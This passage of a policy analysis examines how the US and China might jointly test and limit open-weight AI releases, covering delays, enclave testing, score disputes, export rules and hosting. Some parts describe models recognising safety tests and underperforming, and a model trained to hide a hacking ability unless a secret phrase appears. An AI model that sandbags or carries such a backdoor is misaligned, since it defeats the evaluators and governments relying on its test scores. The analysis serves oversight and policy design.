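| Estimate of the lag | Lag in months | Extra wait, 4-month delay | Extra wait, 7-month delay | Extra wait, 12-month delay |
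|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro, general | 2 | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.3, cyber | 4 | None | 3 months | 8 months |
| AISI, leading open models, cyber | 4–7 | None | 0–3 months | 5–8 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3, cyber | 6–7 | None | 0–1 month | 5–6 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4, five fields | 8 | None | None | 4 months |

A four-month delay would have held back only Kimi K3.1 Pro. A twelve-month delay would hold back releases under every estimate of the lag. The choice of test matters most for a seven-month delay, under which GLM-5.3 would have waited about three months by CAISI's measure and at most one month by Barry's. Negotiators who agreed on seven months would still have to agree on how to measure the lag.

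A four-month delay could still be worth having as insurance. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and the lag has since shrunk. If it keeps shrinking, a delay that blocks almost nothing today will start to hold back releases, so defenders will still have four months.

The governments would also have to decide which event starts the delay. A four-month delay counted from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview for selected defenders, would have ended on 7 August, before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at the end of the month. A seven-month delay would have held those weights until 7 November, and a twelve-month delay until April 2027. But if the delay started only when a model became generally available, Mythos Preview would not have started it. An American company could then postpone a Chinese release by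 keeping its own model private, which Beijing would be unlikely to accept. Starting the delay when defenders first get access would be fairer and would match its purpose.

Delaying a release helps much more against hacking than against biological weapons. A software company can often patch a flaw within months, but a few months would do little to protect people from an engineered virus. NTIA suggested that restricting physical materials may sometimes work better than restricting models, but such controls take time to build and would need to work in many countries. A delay for hacking and a fixed ceiling for biological weapons would make more sense than one rule for both.

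Some supporters of open models would reject even a delay. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that an enforced gap would leave users dependent on a few large companies for the most capable AI, and that restrictions need stronger evidence of harm. This rests partly on the claim that the best models at the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which is no longer true of hacking. The worry about dependence is still fair, although a delay limits how long users depend on closed companies for any given ability.

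Developers might accept a delay more readily if it came with a firm release date. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes something similar for American laboratories, which would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule after independent risk evaluations. In return, the law would protect them from antitrust claims when they cooperated on security. The proposal aims to get more American weights published, so its schedule is a promise to release rather than a minimum wait. US antitrust protection would also mean little to Moonshot or Z.ai, so Beijing would have to offer them a different incentive to wait.

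## Joint testing and trust in the results

A fixed ceiling, a comparison with open models and a delay all depend on test results that both governments believe. Before a developer in either country published a model's weights, the other government would have to accept that the model had scored below the limit.

### What each side wants to hide

Testers and developers each need information that the other wants to keep secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. Developers want to protect the weights, the model's design and the training methods, while testers want to protect their questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to do well or badly on them. Questions about hacking or weapons may also contain dangerous or classified knowledge.

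The tester also has to know that it has the right model, since a developer could submit a weak version and publish a stronger one. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne compare this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in some of the company's cars recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. They suggest that Volkswagen could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test procedure in detail.

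When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the harm from an early leak depends on whether the model passes testing. If it passes, the developer loses a few weeks' head start, but if it fails, the leak does the damage the agreement was meant to prevent, and a rival state may already have a copy. Nobody knows the result in advance, so testers would have to guard every model as if it were going to fail.

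### Four arrangements

The two governments could divide the work in four main ways.

| Who tests | What they must disclose | What could leak | How a side could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side tests its own models | Method, settings and scores | Test questions and ways of drawing out abilities | Test weakly, invent scores or test a different version |
| Each side tests the other's models | Weights, or equally deep access, before release | Weights, model design and the tester's methods | Train the model to underperform; as tester, keep a copy or exaggerate the score |
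| A joint team tests at a neutral site | Weights and questions, to the whole team | Weights, attack methods and weapons knowledge | Tamper with the equipment or copy files |
| A third body certifies | Weights and questions, to that body | Whatever the body fails to protect | Infiltrate or pressure the body, or submit a different version |

Each country would disclose the least by testing its own models. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares four kinds of technical work that rivals might share. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues judged shared protocols and research on verification easier to cooperate on than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure, partly because a protocol can be limited to what both sides already know. But agreeing on a protocol doesn't prove that either side followed it. Even a national tester that followed every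 written rule could make little effort to draw out the model's full abilities if its government wanted the model released.

If each side tested the other's models, the testers would have good reason to try hard, but also to exaggerate, because a failed test would hold back a competitor. The test methods are sensitive too. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a technique for drawing out a model's best performance can make that model more useful, and that a precise test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a score to aim for. A hacking test might also reveal which weaknesses a government knows about in its own infrastructure.

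With a joint team, each side can watch the other work, which makes both weak testing and exaggeration harder. One precedent is the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together during the Cold War on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. Another is the later Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over each other, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country below could inspect the plane first or supply its own. For AI, the equivalent would be a test site with equipment that both sides had inspected and a fixed list of results that the team could take home. Each side would still be giving the other's experts access to its models and test systems, and someone might tamper with either.

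A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needed to know. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne note that this requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. A suitable intermediary would be hard to find. Britain's AISI has the skills, but it has tested a Chinese model together with CAISI, so Beijing might not see it as neutral. Singapore's institute might be more acceptable, though it would need enough staff and computing power to retrain some of the world's largest models.

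### Testing inside a sealed computer

Secure enclaves could reduce the need for a trusted intermediary. An enclave is a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts the data in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. A test runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on the software that will run in the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software actually loaded, and both parties check it.
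3. The developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report the first such test of a company's closed model on another organisation's private questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions that no model had seen before. The testers did not receive the weights, and the design kept the questions from Google.

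The pilot was far smaller than a release test would be. It used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but holding the 1.56-terabyte file for Kimi K3 would take at least 20 such chips. The pilot also only asked the model questions, while a release test would have to retrain the model inside the enclave and let it attack a simulated network.

Trust would be a bigger obstacle than size. An enclave protects both parties only if the chip maker and the cloud provider do not work together against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation report, which is evidence of what software was running. The testers also agreed to let some of Google's code run uninspected. That was reasonable between partners, but a Chinese developer would have to trust several American companies not to help their own government. *Mechanisms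 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification.

Some researchers have proposed hardware or procedures for such tests. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a device that would guarantee to each party that the other learns only the final result. In *Attestable Audits*, Beresford (2025) proposes posting the enclave's signed results to a public registry. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues think both countries would be more willing to trust such a system if they developed it together. They suggest catching hidden backdoors by building the system in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

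### Can anyone inspect an open model?

In The Wire China, Loke and Casper argue that open weights suit cooperation between countries that distrust each other. Researchers anywhere can download an open model and check whether it meets a standard, so neither country has to rely on the other's claims or build special facilities.

Once a model's weights are published, outsiders can test the developer's claims without its help or permission. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes one such test. Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay between that of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and gave it an unpublished software test that CAISI had written. GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

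Tests are still needed before release, despite Loke and Casper's argument, because a release limit has to apply while the weights are secret. At that stage, outsiders depend on whatever access the developer gives them. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models.

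Publishing the weights makes cheating easier to catch. Before a test, the developer could give both governments a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Once the weights were public, the other side could confirm that they were the ones tested and repeat the test. If a Chinese laboratory had reported a 10 percent success rate and CAISI then measured 30 percent, Beijing would have to explain the difference. The other side could check only models that passed, but a government has little reason to complain if its rival wrongly blocks a model made in the rival's own country.

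A workable first agreement might have each country test its own models before release and let the other repeat the tests afterwards. Repeating the tests would not undo a bad release, but a government that expected the other to discover false results within weeks would have a reason to test honestly.

Even with the weights, testers may not find everything. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee has a reason to stress these dangers, since it wants the United States to build an alternative to Chinese models, but the technical point applies to American models too. A developer could train a model to fail at hacking unless the prompt contained a secret phrase, and testers who didn't know the phrase might never see the ability.

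### Existing tests across borders

American officials already test Chinese models regularly. CAISI evaluated several DeepSeek models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025, and DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 in 2026. These tests show that CAISI has the technical skill to check Chinese results, but not that it is neutral. Its first DeepSeek evaluation covered cost, adoption and censorship as well as security, and warned of risks to US national security, so Beijing could reasonably see it as a competitor's report.

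China has tested models too. Loke and Casper report that in 2025 a leading government-affiliated think tank examined 15 Chinese open coding models for misuse and other risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has evaluated both American and Chinese models. Xiao describes a more hostile case, in which China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. If each government publishes findings mainly about the other's products, both will find it hard to accept the other's scores.

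The closest working example of joint testing is an international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in November 2024 without China. It now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It carried out three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025:

- The November 2024 exercise was a pilot that used testing software from Britain and Singapore.
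- The February 2025 exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).
- The July 2025 exercise tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025) lists the same nine participants, and neither the United States nor China is among them.

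Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, a follow-up with South Korea, cites two findings from earlier joint testing. Agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was trying to trick them, because they misjudged what was private or who would see it. Human and automated graders could also disagree about the same result because they understood the task or its context differently. If friendly institutes disagree about whether an agent leaked data, American and Chinese officials will probably disagree about whether a partly working exploit counts.

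The purpose of these exercises was to improve methods, and no release depended on the results. The same methods could be used in an agreement, but nobody has tried them where a participant had a reason to want a particular score.

There appears to be no public record of a joint test by the American and Chinese governments. The statements both governments issued in September, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mention exchanging views and a channel for AI incidents, but not testing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before that agreement, found that American officials, including those at CAISI, had not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community.

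Access has also been one-sided. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Claude Mythos Preview. In June, the US government restricted foreign access to two later Anthropic models, and has since lifted the restriction on only one. American testers can therefore compare Chinese open models with the strongest American ones, with the outer safeguards turned off, but Chinese testers cannot. If the limit or the delay depended on a comparison with the best closed models, China would have to accept American figures for those models.

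### The expertise-authority gap

A trusted score would still have to reach someone who could act on it. The Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the bodies that best understand how to test advanced models mostly cannot decide on their release, while those with political or legal power often cannot test them. Xiao uses the same term but puts the expertise mainly outside government, in companies, universities and specialist safety groups. If Xiao is right, officials may need help from the developers whose models they are judging.

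| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Technical testing | CAISI; the Energy Department and its nuclear security agency; the National Security Agency (NSA) | Shanghai AI Laboratory; Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence; the think tank CAICT; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Regulatory or security authority | Commerce Department's export-control office; National Cyber Director; NSA; no clear owner of release decisions | Cyberspace Administration; industry ministry; planning commission; public and state security ministries |
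| Talks with the other side | Treasury and State Departments | Foreign and commerce ministries |

CAISI has voluntary arrangements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it cannot license or block a model. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations. It published its report on GLM-5.2 in July, so the pause must have been short or had exceptions.

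Some of the best American testing is secret. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting. The executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of hacking ability, led by the security agencies. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release for this test. US officials may trust a classified test more than a public one, but they could hardly ask China to accept a limit based on questions it couldn't see. A shared limit would need a separate test that both countries could share.

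China has no direct counterpart to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country's AI safety work abroad, is a network of institutions and does no testing itself. Several of its members do run tests, but the Asia Society thinks their ties to AI companies and the security services are weaker than CAISI's. The Cyberspace Administration has power over AI services available to the Chinese public, because developers must register with it and pass security assessments. But it specialises in online information and data, and no Chinese body has both expertise in dangerous capabilities and authority over them.

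The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The Asia Society says that neither delegation came from institutions with technical expertise in advanced models and authority over them. Both accounts suggest that each government should send testers and decision-makers together. A release limit would also require each government to name in advance the body whose test score counts and the official who must act on it.

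### When the two sides get different results

Honest testers often get different scores for the same model. CAISI found that its mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt Z.ai supplied. On a well-known programming benchmark, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' because they use different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text the model may produce.

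Even a single institute can report different scores for the same model. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, and its joint assessment with Britain two weeks later gave it 24 percent. A limit of 23 percent would have allowed the model's release under the first score but blocked it under the second.

Statistics can help show whether a disagreement is worth investigating. The standard error of the gap between two success rates, if all attempts are independent, is:

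SE(gap) = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With the limit set at 13 percent, a Chinese laboratory might record 45 complete exploits in 410 attempts (11.0 percent) and CAISI might record 56 in 410 (13.7 percent). The gap is 2.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time, so the two sides should run more attempts. If CAISI instead recorded 66 exploits (16.1 percent), chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the new one only about 3 percent of the time, and the two sides should look for a difference in method.

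Test results are harder to trust when models can recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research laboratory's finding that, within a few months, Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model may perform below its ability when a scenario appears to be a test, and it may recognise one laboratory's setup but not another's. Retraining the model on the tested tasks would probably recover some of the hidden ability, but testers still would not know whether they had found all of it.

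A procedure for settling disputes would need several things in place before the first test:

- a sealed copy of the tested weights, with a fingerprint that both sides hold;
- a full record of every attempt, including the prompts, tools and computing budget;
- a trial run in which both sides reproduce a known score, as CAISI did with two of Z.ai's published results, to rule out faulty setups;
- spare questions that no developer has seen;
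- a referee, a deadline and a rule that the developer withholds the weights until the dispute ends.

When the two sides' tests give different scores, the higher one should normally decide whether the weights can be released. If one competent team gets a model to build an exploit, attackers may manage it too, even if another team failed. This rule would also remove any advantage a country could gain by testing its own models weakly. The side reporting the higher score would have to show that the model did not cheat and that others could repeat the result, which could mean revealing its best techniques to a rival. It might prefer to keep them secret and let the release go ahead. A referee who could repeat the test privately, or a trustworthy enclave, would reduce how much that side had to reveal.

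Without a deadline for settling disagreements over test results, either government could delay a rival's model by disputing every result. The deadline would have to be short, because developers publish new models every few weeks. But if the developer could publish once the deadline passed, its government would have a reason to stall. The agreement could instead require the referee to rule by the deadline on the available evidence, and to block the release if either side had withheld its records.

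## Who could stop a release

Once a test shows that a model exceeds the limit, the developer's government can forbid publication of the weights, and the site that would host them can refuse the file. Cloud companies can refuse to run the model and businesses can refuse to buy it, but these refusals come after the weights are public and can only limit how people use them.

### China's draft export catalogue

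China has gone further than the United States towards a legal check on open releases. By early July 2026, its Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026). The risk-intelligence firm RANE (2026) says that the talks may have covered open models as well as closed ones, and that officials considered making the theft or leak of proprietary model technology an offence under the 2015 National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

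In a speech in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping called for open source and sharing, then for security and control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing wanted both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

The ministry responded on 16 October with Announcement No. 48, issued with the Ministry of Science and Technology. The announcement is a draft revision of China's catalogue of controlled technologies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue has one list of technologies that nobody may export and a longer list of technologies whose export is restricted. The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power.

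The draft's numerical tests for large models appear in Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, which draws on a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The restrictions would apply to a model that meets any one of them:

- more than 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- more than 2 trillion parameters;
- capability in the global top ten.

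The draft would also ban the export of large models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict models of any size trained on "important data". It would restrict AI agents above a set level of performance and ban the export of agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

The catalogue was only a draft, open for public comment until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering at once. According to *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, the duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect and covers exports already under way. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The company must state on the form who will receive the technology, in which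 country, for what purpose and at what price. An open release has no fixed recipient and usually no price, so it fits the form badly.

A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without an export licence. It would need a licence to install the model on a customer's servers abroad, though Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* notes that simpler procedures could apply if the company used its own overseas cloud. A release threshold would likewise cover handing over the weights but not online access.

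### How the draft treats a first open release

The draft excludes technology that has already become public through open-source release or academic papers. New weights are not public until someone publishes them, so a developer could not use this exclusion to escape the controls by publishing its model. The exclusion protects people who pass on copies of weights that are already public.

The ministry deals with that first release separately. 谢 and 黄 (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that making AI technology open-source is one of several kinds of export that would get automatic licences or similar treatment. The ministry calls this 即报即出, roughly "file and export at once". Open releases would not need automatic licences if they were exempt, so a developer publishing a model above one of the three tests would need a licence, which the ministry expects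 to grant almost immediately.

Automatic licences make sense only for the restricted list, because exports on the prohibited list are banned. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, but only restrict AI-assisted searches for software flaws. GLM-5.3 can both find flaws and write code to exploit them. A model like GLM-5.3 could be released under an automatic licence if officials applied the ban only to specialised tools. If they applied it to any model that can write such code, the ban would set a capability threshold for open weights. The ministry says it worries that non-state actors could get hold of such technology, and that concern applies equally to general-purpose models.

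Early signs point to light enforcement. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained the right to publish models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) notes that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, so the clearance mattered for transferring the technology rather than for selling access. The word "obtained" suggests that officials approved something, whereas the announcement requires only registration. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so open releases continued under the interim rules.

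In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued that Beijing was making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, but was not doing so. That seems right, since the ministry would only have to stop granting automatic licences above some level of capability to turn the draft into a release limit. The draft is much milder than the tiers that Chinese legal scholars proposed in May, which would require frontier models to pass a security assessment first.

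The catalogue also serves a different purpose from a safety limit. The ministry's spokesperson said it would remove technologies that were no longer advanced, according to ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). That makes sense if the aim is to protect a technical lead, but a model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer once newer models overtake it.

### The three tests applied to Kimi K3

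Kimi K3 clearly meets the parameter test. People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) gave its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 percent above the threshold and the largest of any open model at the time.

Kimi K3 probably does not meet the compute test of 10^26 FLOP. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula implies that it would have to use about 556 billion parameters per token to reach that limit. That is a fifth of its parameters, whereas DeepSeek's R1 uses about 5.5 percent of its own. At R1's proportion, training Kimi K3 on that many tokens would have taken about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a little over a quarter of the limit.

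Whether Kimi K3 meets the ranking test depends on which ranking is used. It came first in front-end coding but was well behind the best models at hacking.

GLM-5.3 makes a useful comparison because it was much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits and is much smaller.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 trillion parameters | Yes (2.8 trillion) | No (320 billion) |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | Probably not | Probably not; it would take at least 52 trillion tokens |
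| Global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking |

So the parameter test would catch the less dangerous of the two models, and only the ranking test or the entries on hacking could catch the other. The draft doesn't cover either model because both are already public. A new model the size of Kimi K3 would need a licence, but under the ministry's plan its developer would get one almost automatically.

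Under the ranking test, a Chinese model could drop out of the top ten simply because American companies released stronger ones. Its developer could then publish the weights without a licence, although the model would be no safer than before. Officials would also have to decide whether several versions of one model take up several places.

### American powers before publication

US export law has no standing entry for model weights. The abandoned diffusion rule would have created one, but only for closed models. Caixin Global (2025) reported that officials had exempted advanced open models because they thought the economic and social benefits outweighed the threats. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, gives a practical reason: nobody can contain weights once they are public. This is not an argument against a check before a first release.

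Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a broader exception, section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations, takes published, widely disseminated software outside export control, partly to protect free access to information. The American and Chinese rules therefore both leave weights already in general circulation uncontrolled.

The US government has shown that it can act quickly against a closed model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

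Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had told officials about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon possible. Anthropic answered that it exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public notice or comment.

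Commerce soon eased the order. On 26 June it let a list of trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5. The tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the whole order as revoked on 30 June, though by other accounts limits on foreign access to one of the two models remained. The government also influenced a release without an order. In the same month, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, RANE reported.

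If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 that Friday morning, Commerce's letter that evening would have achieved very little. To stop an open release, Commerce would have to send its letter before publication.

Such a letter might have a stronger legal basis than the one to Anthropic. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States access to controlled technology counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights, so Harvard Law Review calls it a considerable stretch to treat the exchange as a release. But Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself, and publishing them would make them available to foreigners everywhere.

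The larger obstacle is the First Amendment. An order not to publish a file looks much more like censorship than an order to suspend a service. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A secret letter with no published standard would be a poor start for such a system. Rozenshtein thinks Congress would have to set the standards and the procedure if the government wants to switch models on and off. Such a law would also give an American release limit a much better chance of lasting.

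Export law is also poorly suited to stopping a release because it concerns foreigners. Just Security argues that controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, while doing little about domestic misuse. An American company could in theory comply by offering the weights only to verified Americans, but one of them could then post the file anywhere.

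The table compares the draft Chinese catalogue with US export law.

| What the company does | China's draft | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Sends unpublished weights abroad | Needs a licence if the model meets one of the tests | No standing rule; Commerce can require a licence by letter |
| Publishes weights for the first time | Needs a licence, granted almost automatically | No standing rule |
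| Passes on weights already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| Sells access online | Exempt | Commerce restricted it for two models in June 2026 |

China's draft covers the transfer of weights but not online access, while the strongest US action targeted online access. A shared threshold would require China to be willing to refuse some of the licences it now plans to grant automatically, and the US to create a licensing power it does not yet have.

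### Hosting sites

Most people get open weights from a few websites, above all Hugging Face. Under MacCarthy's certification plan, US law would require such sites, along with the code-sharing site GitHub and cloud providers, to refuse any foreign open model that lacked a US safety certificate.

This check happens before the public can download anything, which is its main advantage over a takedown order. Someone with a one-gigabit connection could download Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours, so a site that removed it the next morning would be too late.

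A developer refused by Hugging Face could post the weights on a Chinese site, or share them through a peer-to-peer network, in which users pass pieces of a file directly to each other without a central host. Other people could then copy the weights to more sites faster than officials could find them. Hugging Face might still host a copy without knowing, because changing a single number in the file changes the cryptographic fingerprint used to recognize it. To catch disguised copies, the site would have to compare the weights themselves or test every large upload.

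Retrained versions would be even harder to certify. Users upload many altered copies of popular models, any of which might be more dangerous than the certified original. Requiring a certificate for every copy would leave auditors with far more models to test than there are developers. But if altered copies were exempt, a developer could get a weakened version certified and leave others to restore the capabilities it had removed.

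Both governments could narrow the gap by putting the same duty on the hosts they control. A Chinese developer that failed the test would then be unable to release its model on the main Chinese or American sites. People could still share the weights through obscure mirrors and file-sharing networks. Those are inconvenient for a business, but a criminal group that knew where to look could get the weights within a few hours. Certification would therefore mostly limit how many people use a dangerous model, and would do less to stop the most dangerous users.

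### Cloud providers and buyers

Downloading a large model is easier than running it. Kimi K3 needs at least 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold its weights, so most people would have to rent the hardware. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls and recommends that policymakers focus more on the firms that provide access to models. A cloud company that offers a ready-made version of an open model can screen requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can.

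This works less well when a customer rents bare machines and installs the software. The cloud company can then see that its chips are in heavy use, but not necessarily which model is running. To find out, it would have to inspect customers' private work, which would alarm the many companies that choose open models to keep their data to themselves.

It also works less well for smaller models. Stored at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up 320 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight H100 chips. A well-funded criminal group could buy the chips for about $250,000 at 2025 prices and never deal with a cloud company.

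Buyers have the least power to stop a release, but they have some influence on a developer's decision to make one. Z.ai and its rivals publish weights partly to win customers. If large companies and government agencies bought only certified models, a developer would gain less from publishing an uncertified one. Some American agencies already refuse Chinese models. Attackers could still use uncertified models, but the lost sales could matter a good deal to a company deciding whether to ignore the limit.

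### Penalties for something nobody can undo

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that an open release cannot be corrected afterwards. A penalty is therefore useful only if fear of it prevents the breach. For other offences, penalties can usually also force some correction, such as making a polluting factory clean a river or a company recall a faulty car.

For a company that weighs costs against gains, the condition is roughly:

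F > B / p

A penalty deters a company from publishing model weights only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance that the company will have to pay it, exceeds what the company expects to gain. If a company expects $300 million in new business and sees a 60 percent chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $500 million. If the chance is 10 percent, the penalty must exceed $3 billion.

Everyone can see a public release, so a company would probably expect a breach to be noticed, but it might doubt that its own government would punish a national champion. A start-up might also be unable to pay such a large fine. The governments could ask each developer to deposit money before testing, which it would lose if it broke the limit. They could also take away the company's right to sell online access, or hold its executives personally responsible. China's July discussions about using the National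 Security Law point towards personal penalties, though for leaks and theft rather than for a company's own decision to publish.

None of this deters a foreign spy or an angry employee who does not care about the consequences. Developers would need to store unreleased weights so that no single person could copy or publish them.

Penalties between the governments are harder to design. If Beijing allowed the release of a forbidden model, Washington could let American companies release an equally strong one, but that would do little harm to China. The United States would have a better deterrent if it had eased its chip controls in stages in return for China's agreement, because it could tighten them again after a breach. Keeping chips out of the safety talks, as some people want, would remove both this penalty and the incentive to agree.

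Most secret breaches would be releases that nobody admits to. A government could let a company's weights appear on an anonymous site and blame hackers, or give them quietly to a friendly state. If both sides held a sealed copy of every tested model, experts could compare a leaked file with the copies and probably identify the model, even if it had been lightly retrained. They still could not show whether the leak was deliberate. The agreement could avoid disputes over intent by treating any leak of a blocked model as a breach, whatever the cause. This would also give each government a reason to make its developers guard their weights. A private transfer to an ally would leave no public file to compare, so only intelligence agencies would be likely to find it.

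Releases from third countries would need a different remedy, because a French or Korean developer would not be bound by the agreement. One possible source of leverage is American chips. According to Caixin Global, the diffusion rule claimed control over weights developed with those chips wherever the developer was based, although it exempted open models. A new rule without that exemption could reach most of the world's large developers, but not those that train on Chinese chips, and American allies would surely resent it. Those allies may not want a limit at all. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, notes that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting more open AI. The hosting rule would reach foreign developers with less conflict, since any company that wants its model on the main American and Chinese sites would need the certificate. The few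 other countries able to train a model near the limit could be invited to join the agreement, which would probably achieve more than either rule.

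## Why neither government has adopted a shared limit

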